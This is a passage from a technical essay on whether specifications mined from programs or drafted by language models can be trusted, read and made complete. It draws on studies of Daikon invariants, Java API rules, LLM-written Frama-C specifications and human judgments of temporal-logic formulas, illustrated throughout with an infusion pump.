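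Swamy and Lahiri warn that small tests can miss gaps and that people must review the tests too. An agent could also tailor a specification to tests it has seen, so they suggest that a separate agent write the tests and keep them hidden. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) offers another check, aimed at mistakes that a model makes on most attempts and that a majority vote among its drafts would preserve. The method has the model express the user's intent in two languages so different in structure that it is unlikely to make the same mistake in both, then compares the results.

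For the open PCA pump, a small test might describe a patient who takes several boluses soon after start-up, and require the total dose to still be under the limit an hour later. Trying to prove this from the pump's requirements would have failed and exposed the missing rule. A clinician could judge the test without learning formal logic, but a person or an agent would first have to think of this case.

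## Trustworthiness: can a specification learned from a program judge that program?

The main objection to learned specifications is that they are circular. If a specification records what a program does, the program will pass a check against it even when its behaviour is wrong. *Testing Mined Specifications* (Gabel and Su, 2012) calls this "a circular dilemma". To infer a specification reliably, a miner would have to distinguish the program's correct behaviours from its incorrect ones, which itself requires a specification.

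A little notation makes the problem exact. Let B(P) be the set of traces that a program P can produce, and B(S) the set that a specification S accepts. The program meets the specification if

B(P) ⊆ B(S)

which means that S accepts every trace P can produce. A perfect miner would return a specification with B(S) = B(P), and P would pass whatever it did. Real miners see only some of the traces and may discard the rare ones, so a program can violate a specification mined from it. But every such violation is a trace that the miner never saw or threw away. That makes it unusual, and somebody still has to find out whether it is wrong.

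The pump whose programmer typed 100 psi instead of 10 stops too late in every run, so it passes. The mined specification might also reject a correct stop for an empty reservoir if the reservoir never ran empty in the recordings.

### How often Daikon's invariants are right

On short programs from a textbook, Daikon recovered every condition that the book stated formally. It does much worse on ordinary software. In *Are My Invariants Valid?*, Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues (2019) ran it on seven C# projects. Experienced programmers judged the roughly 500 preconditions and postconditions it reported for 35 randomly chosen procedures. They found 31.7% valid, 42.6% invalid and 25.7% irrelevant, meaning unrelated to any variable the procedure uses. Half of the preconditions were invalid.

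One of the procedures adds a number to a counter. Daikon reported that the counter is always zero before the addition, because the tests never added to the same counter twice.

Gabel and Su cite Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer (2009), who found that a third of the inferred conditions were incorrect or irrelevant. The rate probably depends a lot on the code and its tests.

Neither figure measures circularity. The judges in the C# study marked an invariant invalid if they found convincing evidence that it did not hold, and they looked for that evidence mainly in the code. If the code was wrong, an invariant that described it accurately would probably have counted as valid. "The motor stops above 100 psi" is valid in this sense.

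Hellendoorn and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict from a procedure's code whether an invariant is valid. Given one valid and one invalid invariant from the hand-labelled set, it ranked the valid one higher 83% of the time, compared with 61% for a version that saw only the invariants. In one case, Daikon reported that a data stream always exists. The code checks whether the stream exists before using it, so the programmer evidently expected it to be missing sometimes. The network ranked this invariant below almost all the valid ones. Code can therefore contain evidence of what its programmer intended, as well as of what it does, but that evidence doesn't help if the programmer misunderstood the requirement.

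### Common behaviour and required behaviour

A common reply to the circularity objection is that miners can learn from many programs instead of one. If 20 companies' pumps stop at 10 psi and one stops at 100, the odd one out is probably wrong. But this works only if the programs are independent. Pumps that use the same supplier's code will share its mistakes.

A more basic difficulty is that programs often do things that nothing requires. Le Goues and Weimer (2012), in *Measuring Code Quality to Improve Specification Mining*, study rules of the form "whenever a happens, b must happen later". For example, a program that opens a file must later close it. They describe an earlier miner based on the assumption, shared by Ammons and colleagues, that common behaviour is usually correct. It ranked rules by how consistently programs followed them. On a million lines of Java, it produced 2,808 rules,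 of which 13 were real. The false ones included a rule that one "print" must follow another.

Le Goues and Weimer thought miners went wrong by treating all code as equally trustworthy. In an earlier version of the work, *Specification Mining With Few False Positives* (2009), they compare mining to learning English grammar from high-school students' essays, where it would be wise to rely on the students who passed. Their miner estimates the quality of the code behind each trace from seven measures, including how recently the code changed, how much of the project its author wrote, whether it was copied from elsewhere, and how readable it is.

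The table compares two candidate rules from the same project. The earlier miner ranked them close together. A program that calls getReadAccess must later call doneReading. Programs that call isConstant often call isEvaluated later, but they don't have to.

| Measure | Required rule: code that follows it | Required rule: code that breaks it | Unnecessary rule: code that follows it | Unnecessary rule: code that breaks it |
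|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that the code runs | 39% | 4% | 31% | 58% |
| Highest readability score (0 to 1) | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Average revision of the last change (out of 29,324) | 15,387 | 20,884 | 25,189 | 19,238 |

Programmers broke the required rule in code that seldom runs, is harder to read and was changed more recently, where mistakes are likely. Violations of the unnecessary rule showed the opposite pattern.

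To combine the measures, Le Goues and Weimer labelled known rules as true or false and used linear regression to find a weight for each measure and a cutoff. They tried the miner on 1.5 million lines of Java. With a cutoff that balanced finding true rules against avoiding false ones, 63% of the proposed rules were false. With a stricter cutoff, one proposed rule (3%) was false, but the miner found about a third as many true rules as their previous miner.

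The one false rule was that a program must commit every database transaction it begins. A program may also cancel a transaction, but too little of the code did this for the miner to learn it. Similarly, if almost every infusion in a pump's records ran to the end, a miner could wrongly infer that a clinician may not stop one early.

Weighting by quality partly answers the circularity objection, because the version history and the human labels add information that isn't in the program's behaviour. But the measures favour old, stable code by a project's main authors. If the lead engineer set the 100 psi threshold ten years ago and nobody has changed it since, the miner would weight it heavily. Le Goues and Weimer did not check whether the hundreds of violations their rules found were real bugs.

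### Learning from a version that people already trust

A maker could also judge new software against a specification mined from an old pump that has worked for years. The specification then comes from a different program than the one being judged. If the old pump stops at 10 psi and a programmer types 100 in the new one, the mined rule exposes the mistake.

But this kind of check detects changes, including improvements, so it would also report the safer pump that runs its motor backwards after a blockage. It would miss any fault that the old and new pumps share. A pump built to the open PCA pump's requirements could run for years without a limit on basal flow, and a specification mined from it would have the same gap. Years of use are good evidence about common situations, but much weaker evidence about a rare combination of boluses and basal flow.

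### Breaking the program to see whether a rule matters

Gabel and Su define a true specification as one that is necessary for the program to be correct. Their tool tests this by breaking the rule on purpose. For a rule that a program must call f before g, it works like this:

1. The tool finds where the program follows the rule while its tests run.
2. It alters the program so that f waits until g has finished, and changes as little else as possible.
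3. It runs the tests on the altered program.
4. If the altered program finishes and passes, the rule is probably false. If it breaks the rule and then crashes or fails a test, the rule is probably true.

In one program, delaying a call to "reset" until after "execute" caused an immediate crash, so the rule was real. In another, the order in which the program set two file attributes made no difference. A third program seemed to run normally but generated invalid Java code, which made a test fail much later.

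The tool examined 7,848 rules that a simple miner had found in ten Java programs and classified 7,111 of them, or 91%, as likely to be false. For 4,303 of these, the altered program passed every test. For another 963, the tool could find no way to break the rule, often because one procedure calls the other. For the remaining 1,845, the program crashed before it reached the second call, which Gabel and Su admit is weaker evidence. They read the source code for 25 of the rejected rules and agreed with each rejection.

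A programmer could easily miss some of the 737 rules that survived. In the search library Lucene, for instance, saving changes to an index after closing it corrupts the index without an error message.

But the tool still needs a way to judge whether an altered program is correct. It can use tests that people wrote, or record how the original program responds to random inputs and assume that those responses are right. Suppose an engineer applied the same idea to the rule that the pump stops above 100 psi. If the original pump were the standard, the rule would count as necessary, because any other threshold would change the pump's behaviour. But the original pump would fail a test written from the requirement, in which the line is blocked and the sensor reads 20 psi. Altering programs is a good way to remove accidental rules, but the knowledge of what is right has to come from the people who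 wrote the tests.

### Written and mined rules on 200 Java projects

Developers can also mine rules from some programs and use them to judge others. This removes most of the circularity, but the rules may not apply to the other programs. In *How Good Are the Specs?*, Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues (2016) tested how well such rules find bugs and compared them with written ones.

All the rules were about how to use Java's standard library. Other researchers had written 182 of them from sentences in the library's documentation about what programmers must or should do. A miner had inferred the other 17 from large sets of traces. Legunsen and colleagues ran the tests of 200 open-source projects while a runtime monitor checked the rules, then inspected a selection of the violations. When they thought a violation was a real bug, they sent the project's developers a fix. The inspections and fixes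 took about 1,200 hours.

| | Written rules | Mined rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules monitored | 182 | 17 |
| Violations reported | 5,263 | 1,141 |
| Violations inspected | 652 | 200 (random sample) |
| Too hard to judge | 12 | 10 |
| Real bugs | 110 | 4 |
| False alarms | 530 | 186 |
| False-alarm rate, without the hard cases | 82.81% | 97.89% |
| Rules that exposed at least one bug | 11 | 3 |

Some violations had the same cause, so the 114 real ones came from 97 bugs. Developers had already fixed two of them. Legunsen and colleagues reported the other 95, and by the time the paper appeared, developers had fixed 74 and rejected three. Written rules had already exposed three of the four bugs found with mined rules.

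The written rules also did badly. The rule that caused the most false alarms often appears as an example in research papers. It applies to iterators, which return the items in a collection one at a time, and requires a program to check that there is another item before requesting it. Of 154 violations that the inspectors could judge, 150 were false alarms. For example, a program that has just checked that a list isn't empty can safely request the first item without checking again.

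The miner had found almost the same rule, and 98% of the reported violations of it were false alarms. The mined version also forbade a program from making the query twice in a row, which is harmless. It hardly mattered whether a person or an algorithm had produced this rule, because both versions were too strong for the same reason.

In *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 161 of the written rules on 18 larger and better-tested projects. They left out the mined rules, which had revealed few additional bugs the first time. About 86% of the 742 violations were false alarms.

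The gap between 83% and 98% seems to show that people write better rules than miners find, but it depends heavily on which rules the researchers left out. They started with 223 mined rules and dropped 206 before monitoring anything. Some of these were too large to understand, some concerned rarely used libraries, and some imposed a pointless order on unrelated calls. They also set aside 21 written rules that were broken, always raised false alarms or could not reveal real bugs, but only after counting those rules' violations. All 4,611 violations of written rules that nobody inspected came from these 21. If every one was a false alarm, the rate for written rules rises to

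(530 + 4,611) / (640 + 4,611) = 97.9%

which is the same as for the mined rules. The mined rules would presumably also look worse with the 206 put back, so the two rates can't show which method is better.

The comparison is also weak evidence about pumps. Outsiders based the written rules on general advice about a library, and the rules did not describe what any of the 200 projects was for. A false-alarm rate also measures only how often a rule is too strong, and nobody counted the bugs the rules missed. The study does show that a handwritten rule can be wrong.

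### Drafts from models that have seen faulty code

A language model that reads the requirement can avoid copying the program's mistakes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* tests whether models copy them anyway. It uses 500 programming-contest problems and 1,403 C programs that people had submitted as solutions, 903 of which give wrong answers. The researchers gave three models each problem's description and a program, without saying whether the program was correct. Each model drafted a specification for Frama-C, a C verifier, which should reject a faulty program if the specification is faithful to the description.

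One of the problems concerns a shape made of square cells. At order 1 it is a single cell, and each further order adds every cell that shares a side with the shape so far. Orders 1, 2 and 3 therefore have 1, 5 and 13 cells, and the correct formula is 2n(n − 1) + 1. Suppose a programmer looks at the first two orders and assumes that each new order adds four cells. This faulty program returns 4(n − 1) + 1, which is 9 for order 3. If r is the program's answer, a model might draft any of these postconditions:

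| Draft | Order 2: program returns 5 (right) | Order 3: program returns 9 (wrong) | Verifier's verdict on the program | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2n(n − 1) + 1 | accepts | rejects | fails | Faithful |
| r = n² | rejects | accepts | fails | Wrong |
| r = 4(n − 1) + 1 | accepts | accepts | passes | Misled |
| r ≥ 1 | accepts | accepts | passes | Weak |

The wrong draft makes the program fail, but for a bad reason. The misled draft repeats the programmer's mistake, and the weak one is true but requires too little. The models' drafts for the 903 faulty programs fell into these categories:

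| Category | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Wrong | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Misled | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Unclassified | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Not well formed | 413 | 176 | 390 |

Each model produced a faithful specification for about a quarter of the faulty programs. Of the few drafts that let a faulty program pass, 111 were misled and 74 were weak.

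The split between misled and weak drafts is less certain than it appears. The researchers sorted the drafts automatically by running each faulty program on up to 40 tests, with the draft as a runtime check. A draft that had passed the verifier counted as weak if it accepted at least 60% of the runs with wrong answers and rejected at most 10% of those with right answers, and as misled otherwise. By these criteria, the misled draft in the example would count as weak, because it accepts everything the faulty program does. People also classified 150 drafts by hand, which gives better evidence. They called 48 misled and 27 weak, and their labels agreed moderately well with the automatic ones.

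The results for the 500 correct programs suggest why a model might copy code. When the three models saw only the code, the verifier proved the program correct against 23% of their draft specifications. This fell to 18% when they also saw the requirement, and to 9% when they saw the requirement and the function's name and inputs but not the rest of the code. For the shape made of cells, GPT-5.5 copied the formula when it saw only the code, and the verifier proved the program correct immediately. When it also saw the requirement, it defined the number of cells one order at a time, as the requirement does, and the verifier could not complete the proof. So a benchmark that uses only correct programs and counts successful proofs rewards models for copying.

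A pass is still some evidence that a program is correct. With GPT-5.5's drafts, 25% of the correct programs and 3.7% of the faulty ones passed, so a correct program was about seven times as likely to pass. If half of all programs were faulty, about one in eight programs that passed would be faulty, which is far too many for an infusion pump. With GPT-5.4-mini, a correct program was only 1.6 times as likely to pass. A failure is weak evidence that a program is faulty, because three-quarters of the correct programs also failed with GPT-5.5's drafts.

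Better proof tools could make the problem worse. With GPT-5.5's drafts, no faulty program with nested loops passed, but only 5 of the 172 correct ones did. The verifier could prove hardly anything about such programs, so a faulty one had little chance of passing even if the draft was wrong. A stronger verifier might let more faulty programs through.

The researchers also tried a repair loop in which a second model could accept a draft even though the program had failed. The loop raised the share of faithful drafts for faulty programs from 25% to 29%. GPT-5.5 did best after one round of repairs and then got worse, perhaps because further rounds made its drafts more like the faulty code.

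HoarePrompt, which has a model reason through a program in ordinary language and then judge whether the program meets the requirement, did much better without a formal specification. On 557 of the programs, it scored 91% with GPT-5.5, averaged over correct and faulty programs. GPT-5.5's specifications scored 26%, or 31% with repairs. The scoring was hard on the specifications, because it counted as mistakes both faulty programs rejected for a bad reason and correct programs that the verifier could not prove. Still, a team that wanted only a quick opinion on its code would have done better to ask the model directly.

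The study may underestimate what models can do. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning mode, and they could not classify 42% of GPT-5.5's well-formed drafts, some of which may be faithful. People who checked a sample found 41 faithful drafts in it, while the automatic method found 29. On the other hand, the automatic method doesn't check whether a draft also rejects right answers, so it may have counted some drafts that are too strong as faithful. Contest problems are also short and unusually clear, and a pump's requirements would probably be harder for a model.

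### An experiment that could settle the question

The models always saw the faulty program, so the results can't show how much the code misled them. The researchers could repeat the test on the same 903 programs, hiding all the code except each function's name and inputs. If a draft still agreed with a faulty program, the model would have misread the problem in the same way as human programmers. Proofs would fail more often without the code, so a model might write the postcondition first and see the code only when adding the details the proof needs.

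A broader experiment would use controllers for pumps or similar devices, with faults known only to the researchers. Some faults would be new in the latest version, some would date from the first, and some would appear in every maker's product. Engineers would write specifications from the requirements, mining tools would infer them from older versions and other makers' devices, and models would draft them with and without access to the code. The researchers would filter all the specifications the same way, then count the faults each one catches and the correct behaviours it rejects. Mined specifications should catch many of the new faults and few of those found in every product. If model-drafted specifications caught the shared faults about as often as the engineers' did, the circularity objection would no longer apply to them.

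## Interpretability: can people tell whether a specification is right?

If a mining tool returns the rule "the pump stops above 100 psi", an engineer who reads it can see that the threshold is ten times too high. The engineer can catch this mistake even if the tool learned it from the program. Checking the program against the rule would not reveal it, because the two would agree. This only works if people can tell what a specification allows. Critics doubt that people can do this with learned specifications, but their objection to a trained network differs from their objection to a formula.

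### Unreadable networks and unexplained formulas

No weight in a network trained on pressure recordings stands for a threshold, a deadline or anything else an engineer could compare with the requirement. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, contrast such networks with formulas, in which nearly every number has a meaning. They think researchers who call learned formulas interpretable usually mean that the numbers have meanings and that the formula is within some unstated limit on length.

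A formula can have a definite meaning and still make little sense to a reader. Siu and colleagues quote a learned formula that, in plain terms, requires v to stay at or above 3.31 from time 473 to 490 if z stays below 1.69 from 470 to 491. Otherwise, it requires y to drop below 10.54 at some point from 473 to 491. A patient reader can work out which recordings satisfy the formula, but cannot tell from it why the limit is 1.69 or why the period starts at 470.

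Learners prefer small formulas partly to avoid results like this, but the preference can cost accuracy. Suppose the pump must stop for a blockage (b), an empty reservoir (e) or an air bubble (a):

G((b ∨ e ∨ a) → X s)

where ∨ means "or". This formula has nine parts. A learner limited to five could return G(b → X s), but would have no room for the other two hazards. If 100 recordings show pumps that failed to stop, 90 after a blockage and 10 after one of the other events, the short formula wrongly accepts those 10. A learner that tolerates a few errors for the sake of brevity might well choose it.

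It isn't clear how much shorter formulas help readers. Siu and colleagues had people judge formulas of 17 to 49 symbols and found no significant effect of length, although mistakes were slightly more common with the longer ones. A formula with thousands of symbols would surely be harder to judge, but nothing suggests that cutting one from 40 symbols to 20 helps readers enough to justify leaving out a hazard.

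### No record of the reasons

In *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications*, Gordon and Matskevich (2023) object to using machine learning to translate requirements into logic. A learned translation usually comes without the independently checkable evidence that a proof assistant produces. If the result is surprising, nobody can find out which word the model mistranslated, or correct the translation of that word alone. Some tools highlight the words that most influenced the output, but they don't show the meaning the model assigned to them.

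Their alternative is a grammar written inside Lean, with a dictionary that gives each word a grammatical role and a meaning. It handles the sentence "four is even" like this:

1. "Four" is a noun phrase that means the number 4.
2. "Even" is an adjective that means the property of being even.
3. "Is" takes an adjective on its right and a noun phrase on its left, and applies the property to the thing.

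The result is the formal statement even(4) and a certificate that records how the grammar interpreted and combined the words. With a modest dictionary and small changes to the wording, the prototype correctly translated descriptions of specifications from a popular textbook.

For the pump, such a certificate would show whether "stopped" meant that the motor was off or that no drug was moving towards the patient. The difference mattered when the improved pump ran its motor backwards. An engineer would still have to decide which meaning the requirement should have.

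The complaint also applies to written specifications. Gordon and Matskevich point out that when people do the translating, the only record is whatever notes they leave, mostly in ordinary language. A colleague can later ask the engineer for the reasons, if the engineer still works there. The colleague can also ask a language model, but its answer may not describe how it arrived at the formula.

### Students and Daikon's invariants

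Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding User Understanding*, tested how well people judge mined invariants. The participants were 11 graduate students at one Korean university and 19 undergraduates at another. Each got a printout of a small Java class that implemented a stack, a matrix or a polynomial. The students first wrote five invariants of their own to get to know the code. They then marked each of Daikon's 84 to 127 inferred invariants correct or incorrect.

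To find the right answers, the researchers ran random tests for 24 hours per class and examined the surviving invariants by hand. The table shows the average share of invariants that the students misjudged.

| Class | Graduates: correct invariants | Graduates: incorrect invariants | Undergraduates: correct invariants | Undergraduates: incorrect invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | 9.1% | 44.5% | 25.5% | 58.6% |
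| Matrix | 24.1% | 26.1% | 31.0% | 39.9% |
| Polynomial | 28.6% | 53.9% | 31.7% | 45.3% |

(The paper's introduction gives 39.8% as the highest figure for correct invariants, but its results table and abstract support 31.7%.)

Review by such readers helps only a little. For the polynomial class, the undergraduates saw about 70 correct invariants and 14 incorrect ones. At these rates, an average student would keep 48 correct and 6 incorrect invariants. The share of incorrect invariants would fall from 17% to 12%, but the student would also reject 22 correct ones.

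Most students accepted an incorrect invariant about reading the top item of the stack. The code returns "null", a marker for "nothing", when the stack is empty, and Daikon reported that the result is null exactly when the stack is empty. But a program can also put a null on the stack and read it back. The rule matched what the students expected, and only this unusual case contradicts it.

Staats and colleagues could not predict which invariants students would misjudge. Mistakes were at most weakly related to the size of the invariant and the student's grades or years of programming. They suggest that mining tools should explain why they report each invariant, so that readers can look for flaws in the reasoning.

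In one respect, the students had an easier job than a pump maker's reviewers, because they could assume the code was correct and only had to decide whether each invariant matched it.

### The same job with a checker

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Invariant Inference for Static Checking*, Nimmer and Ernst (2001) gave 33 experienced programmers an hour to annotate each of two small programs so that ESC/Java, a tool that analyses code without running it, could confirm that the program could not crash. Some participants started with Daikon's suggestions, between 17% and 63% of which were wrong because they came from deliberately poor tests.

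On the two easier programs, 33% of attempts without help succeeded, compared with 69% of those with Daikon or another annotation tool. About 98% of the final annotations on these programs were right, and Daikon's users did no worse than the others. Most of Daikon's users said it was easy to remove the wrong suggestions because the checker's warnings pointed to them, but about a third complained of too many suggestions. Nobody finished the hardest program, with or without help.

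The checker did not prevent every misunderstanding. One program arranged items in a tree, and in all the test data each item's parent happened to have a lower number than the item. The textbook's diagrams had the same pattern. Daikon reported it as a rule, and some participants believed it and spent time trying to prove it.

One of the programs was the same stack class that Staats and colleagues used, so the checker probably explains much of the difference, though the tasks were not identical. But ESC/Java only compares annotations with the code, so a person would still have to notice any mistake that appears in both.

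### Misreading written formulas

People have similar trouble with formulas that other people wrote. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how well people understand LTL, after a speaker at a research colloquium explained it incorrectly and the audience did not notice. Students on a logic course and researchers who had used LTL translated short formulas into English and short English sentences into LTL. Most of the questions were about a panel with three coloured lights.

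| Participants | Wrong answers, LTL to English | Wrong answers, English to LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing was to leave out a G. An engineer who did this with the pump rule would write b → X s, which applies only to cycle 0, so the pump could ignore every later blockage. Many participants also misread "until". If k means that a clinician acknowledges the alarm, then

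s U k

requires the pump to stay stopped until someone acknowledges the alarm, and also requires that someone eventually does. About half of the 57 students overlooked this second condition in formulas of that kind.

People made about half as many mistakes reading LTL as writing it, which favours learned formulas in one respect, because people have to review them but not write them. But the reading questions tested only whether people understood what a formula means. To validate a specification, a reader also has to decide whether every run it allows is acceptable.

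Siu and colleagues tested that harder task with 62 people, most of them members of the public and 13 familiar with formal methods. Each saw 30 maps of a capture-the-flag game, with signal temporal logic rules for the blue team's movements, and had to judge whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. They could answer yes, no because some permitted plan loses, or no because no plan can obey the rules.

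On average, participants got 45% right, whereas guessing would give about 33%. They did well when the specification was valid, but were usually wrong when it allowed the blue team to lose. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reader could make the same mistake with G(b → F s) by picturing a pump that stops promptly and not considering one that keeps running until cycle 40.

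A pump assessor would have more training than most of these participants and would know the device, so the 45% is weak evidence of how an assessor would do. But it does undermine the common claim that temporal-logic specifications are interpretable. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, and none had tested it on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

### Translating the formula into English

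Letting readers work from ordinary language, as FRET's users do, may not help them tell whether a specification is right. Siu and colleagues presented some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their scores, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the main difficulty. Earlier experiments they review suggest that everyday wording can even do harm, because people fall back on the loose reasoning they use in conversation.

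An explanatory comment next to the formula may not be enough either. In the first of two studies in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 participants judged whether postconditions accurately described functions. The researchers varied whether the postcondition was correct and whether it came with a good comment, a poor one or none. Overall, they concluded that programmers judge LLM-generated assertions poorly and are overconfident in their judgments.

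That overconfidence makes favourable ratings hard to interpret. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated specifications that a language model had drafted for real C code. The students rated these about as highly as the reference specifications, both for helping them understand the code and for capturing what it was meant to do. But the researchers did not test whether the students could spot a wrong specification.

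Models can also read the specification in place of people. In *claimcheck* (Amster, 2026), one model translates a formal specification back into English without access to the original requirement, and a second model judges whether the translation and the requirement require the same behavior. For G(b → F s), the translation might be "after a blockage, the pump stops at some point". If the requirement was for the pump to stop immediately, the missing deadline is easy to spot. The second model scored 1.4 to 4.5 points lower when it was also given the formal specification.

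Models may also find mistakes that people have overlooked. An AI audit in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) flagged 80 of a benchmark's 161 reference specifications at least once. Claude attributed 34 of these to errors of meaning, most often a wrong interpretation of the problem, and the others to pitfalls of the Lean language. But a flag may be wrong, so a person still has to decide whether the model interpreted the requirement correctly.

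### Asking about examples

People can look at what a rule allows instead of reading it. In a follow-up also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had 55 people judge specifications for a similar game. Before answering, some participants had to draw either three routes that obeyed the specification and won, to call it valid, or one that obeyed it and lost, to call it invalid. For one group, a program also checked that each route obeyed the specification.

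| Group | Correct answers (guessing gives 50%) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. In the group without feedback, people who wrongly judged an invalid specification to be valid were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it than people who judged it correctly. Presumably those who were wrong had drawn three good routes and concluded that the specification was fine. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software should find the awkward cases and show them to the reader.

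TiCoder, which discards AI-written programs that disagree with a user's answers, works roughly like this. It has a language model write some tests and picks the one that best divides the programs. If p programs pass a test and f fail it, the test's score is

min(p, f) / max(p, f)

A test scores 2/3 if two of five programs pass it and 1/4 if four do. TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score.

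Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, studied whether judging tests helps people identify correct code. Ten of the 15 participants were PhD students, though Lahiri describes the group as professional developers. Each participant did three short tasks, which involved finding the one correct program among five. Those who only read and ran the programs succeeded 40% of the time. Those who first accepted or rejected two tests succeeded 84% of the time, took no longer and found the work less demanding. Part of the gain may come from having only three or four programs left to compare.

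When people had to supply the expected result themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, not significantly better than 40%. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0, but half of the people who had to supply it wrote 3. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 accepted it, but Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not have rejected a proposed answer of 3. Such a mistake would make TiCoder discard every correct program.

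This is the most promising reply, but the evidence comes from a small study in which people judged programs rather than formulas. Roy and Huang's learner uses similar questions about formulas, though so far only a program has supplied the answers. For the pump, a tool could show a clinician a run in which the line blocks and the pump keeps going for 38 cycles. The clinician could say whether that is acceptable without knowing any LTL.

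Of these replies, only examples work for a trained network, since a person can look at a recording and see how the network classified it. Formulas still have an advantage, because software can often work out exactly where two formulas differ and show the reader a case. For a large network, it is much harder to know which recordings to show or when the reader has seen enough.

### Planting faults for readers to find

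*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a planned readability test with some useful safeguards. The test will present five specifications, each in two formal languages, after an outsider has confirmed that both versions mean the same thing. Someone other than the authors will write the questions. To catch readers who answer from memory, each set will include one question that the specification doesn't answer, and one specification will contain a deliberately wrong clause.

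A similar test could settle much of the argument about pumps. Pump engineers, clinicians and assessors would judge specifications from engineers, mining tools and language models without knowing the source of each. The researchers would plant faults, such as a threshold of 100 psi or a missing deadline. Some readers would see the formula, some an English version, and some a set of runs that a tool had chosen, each marked as satisfying or violating the formula. Another group would see only how a trained network classified runs, after the researchers had put the same faults into its training data.

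The researchers would count the faults each group caught and the correct rules it rejected. If readers caught as many faults in learned formulas as in the engineers' own, the objection would apply only to networks. If readers of the formulas caught no more faults than people who saw only the network's verdicts, readability would be a poor reason to prefer a formula.

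## Completeness: what written and learned specifications leave out

An engineer who reads a formula can spot a wrong threshold because the number is on the page, but an omitted rule, such as the open PCA pump's missing limit on basal flow, is harder to notice.

Critics of specification mining argue that a mining tool can't learn a rule about something that never happens in its recordings. But people who write specifications also leave gaps, usually for situations nobody imagined. Either kind of gap could kill a patient, and engineers need different ways of looking for each.

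### Why correct recordings are not enough

Ammons and colleagues first defined exactly what a specification miner should do, found that no miner could do it, and then weakened the definition three times.

Let I be the set of all traces of calls to a library, and C the set of correct ones. In the first version of the problem, the specification miner receives unlabeled traces from I and must return a state machine that generates exactly the traces in C. This has no solution in general, because there may be no program that can list the members of C. The researchers therefore required C to be regular, which means that a machine with a finite number of states can generate it.

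Whole traces often fail this condition. A program might reserve memory for n items and later release all n. A machine with a fixed number of states can't check that the two counts match, because n has no upper limit. The miner therefore cuts each trace into scenarios that involve at most k objects. With k = 1, every scenario in this example is one reservation followed by one release.

In the second version, C is a regular set of scenarios, and the training data may contain errors. Learning C then fails because any collection of scenarios counts as valid data for any C. If some recorded pumps stop for a blockage and others keep running, the recordings fit both a rule that pumps must stop and a rule that they must not.

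In the third version, the miner receives only correct scenarios, in an endless sequence that includes each one at least once. It may revise its answer after every scenario, but it must eventually settle permanently on the right machine. E. Mark Gold had proved that no method can do this for every regular set.

The pump can illustrate the proof. Suppose each recording covers one infusion and shows how many boluses the patient received. Let Lₙ be the rule that allows at most n boluses per infusion, and L∞ the rule that allows any number. Now suppose a miner could learn all these rules.

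1. Show the miner infusions without a bolus until it answers L₀. It has to do so at some point, because L₀ might be the right rule.
2. Show it infusions with no bolus and with one bolus, over and over, until it answers L₁.
3. Continue in the same way with two boluses, three boluses and so on.

The full sequence contains every number of boluses, so it is valid data for L∞. But the miner's output keeps changing and never settles on L∞, which contradicts the assumption that it could learn all the rules. A miner that output L∞ early would be right for this sequence, but it could be wrong about a pump that has a limit and produces the same early recordings. Correct recordings alone can't show whether a pump has a dose limit or nobody has asked for more yet.

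Recordings of bad scenarios remove this obstacle. The miner can list all state machines in order of increasing size and always choose the first one that fits the recordings. If every good and bad scenario eventually appears with the right label, each wrong machine listed before the right one will eventually misclassify a scenario and be ruled out. One infusion labelled as an overdose is enough to rule out L∞.

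The fourth version uses probabilities instead of labels. It assumes a machine M that generates correct scenarios often and incorrect ones rarely, with probabilities P. The miner must find a machine with similar probabilities P̂, so that

D(P, P̂) ≤ ε

where D measures the distance between the two and ε is the error the user will tolerate. It may fail with a small probability δ, but it has to work in a reasonable time. Other researchers had already shown that no efficient method can do this for the usual choices of D. An efficient method does exist for certain machines without loops, but many useful rules need loops, for instance to let a program read from a connection repeatedly. Ammons and colleagues settled for a method that has no guarantee but tends to produce short specifications.

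These results concern the worst case, and the miner did find real bugs. But even a perfect solution to the fourth version could leave out a safety rule. Suppose D is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P̂ give to any set of scenarios, and ε is 0.01. If an air bubble stops the pump in one infusion in 1,000, the learned machine can omit every such stop and P̂ can still be close enough to P. This approach treats rare behaviour as probably wrong, although stopping for a bubble is both rare and correct.

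### The strongest formula that fits

A program that learns temporal logic formulas only from recordings of good behavior can't just choose the smallest formula that fits them, because that formula is always "true", which allows every behavior. According to *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022), a learner without bad examples also has to look for a formula that is specific to the good ones.

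Roy and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022). Neider and Roy summarize it as a search for a formula φ that meets three conditions:

- Every good trace satisfies φ.
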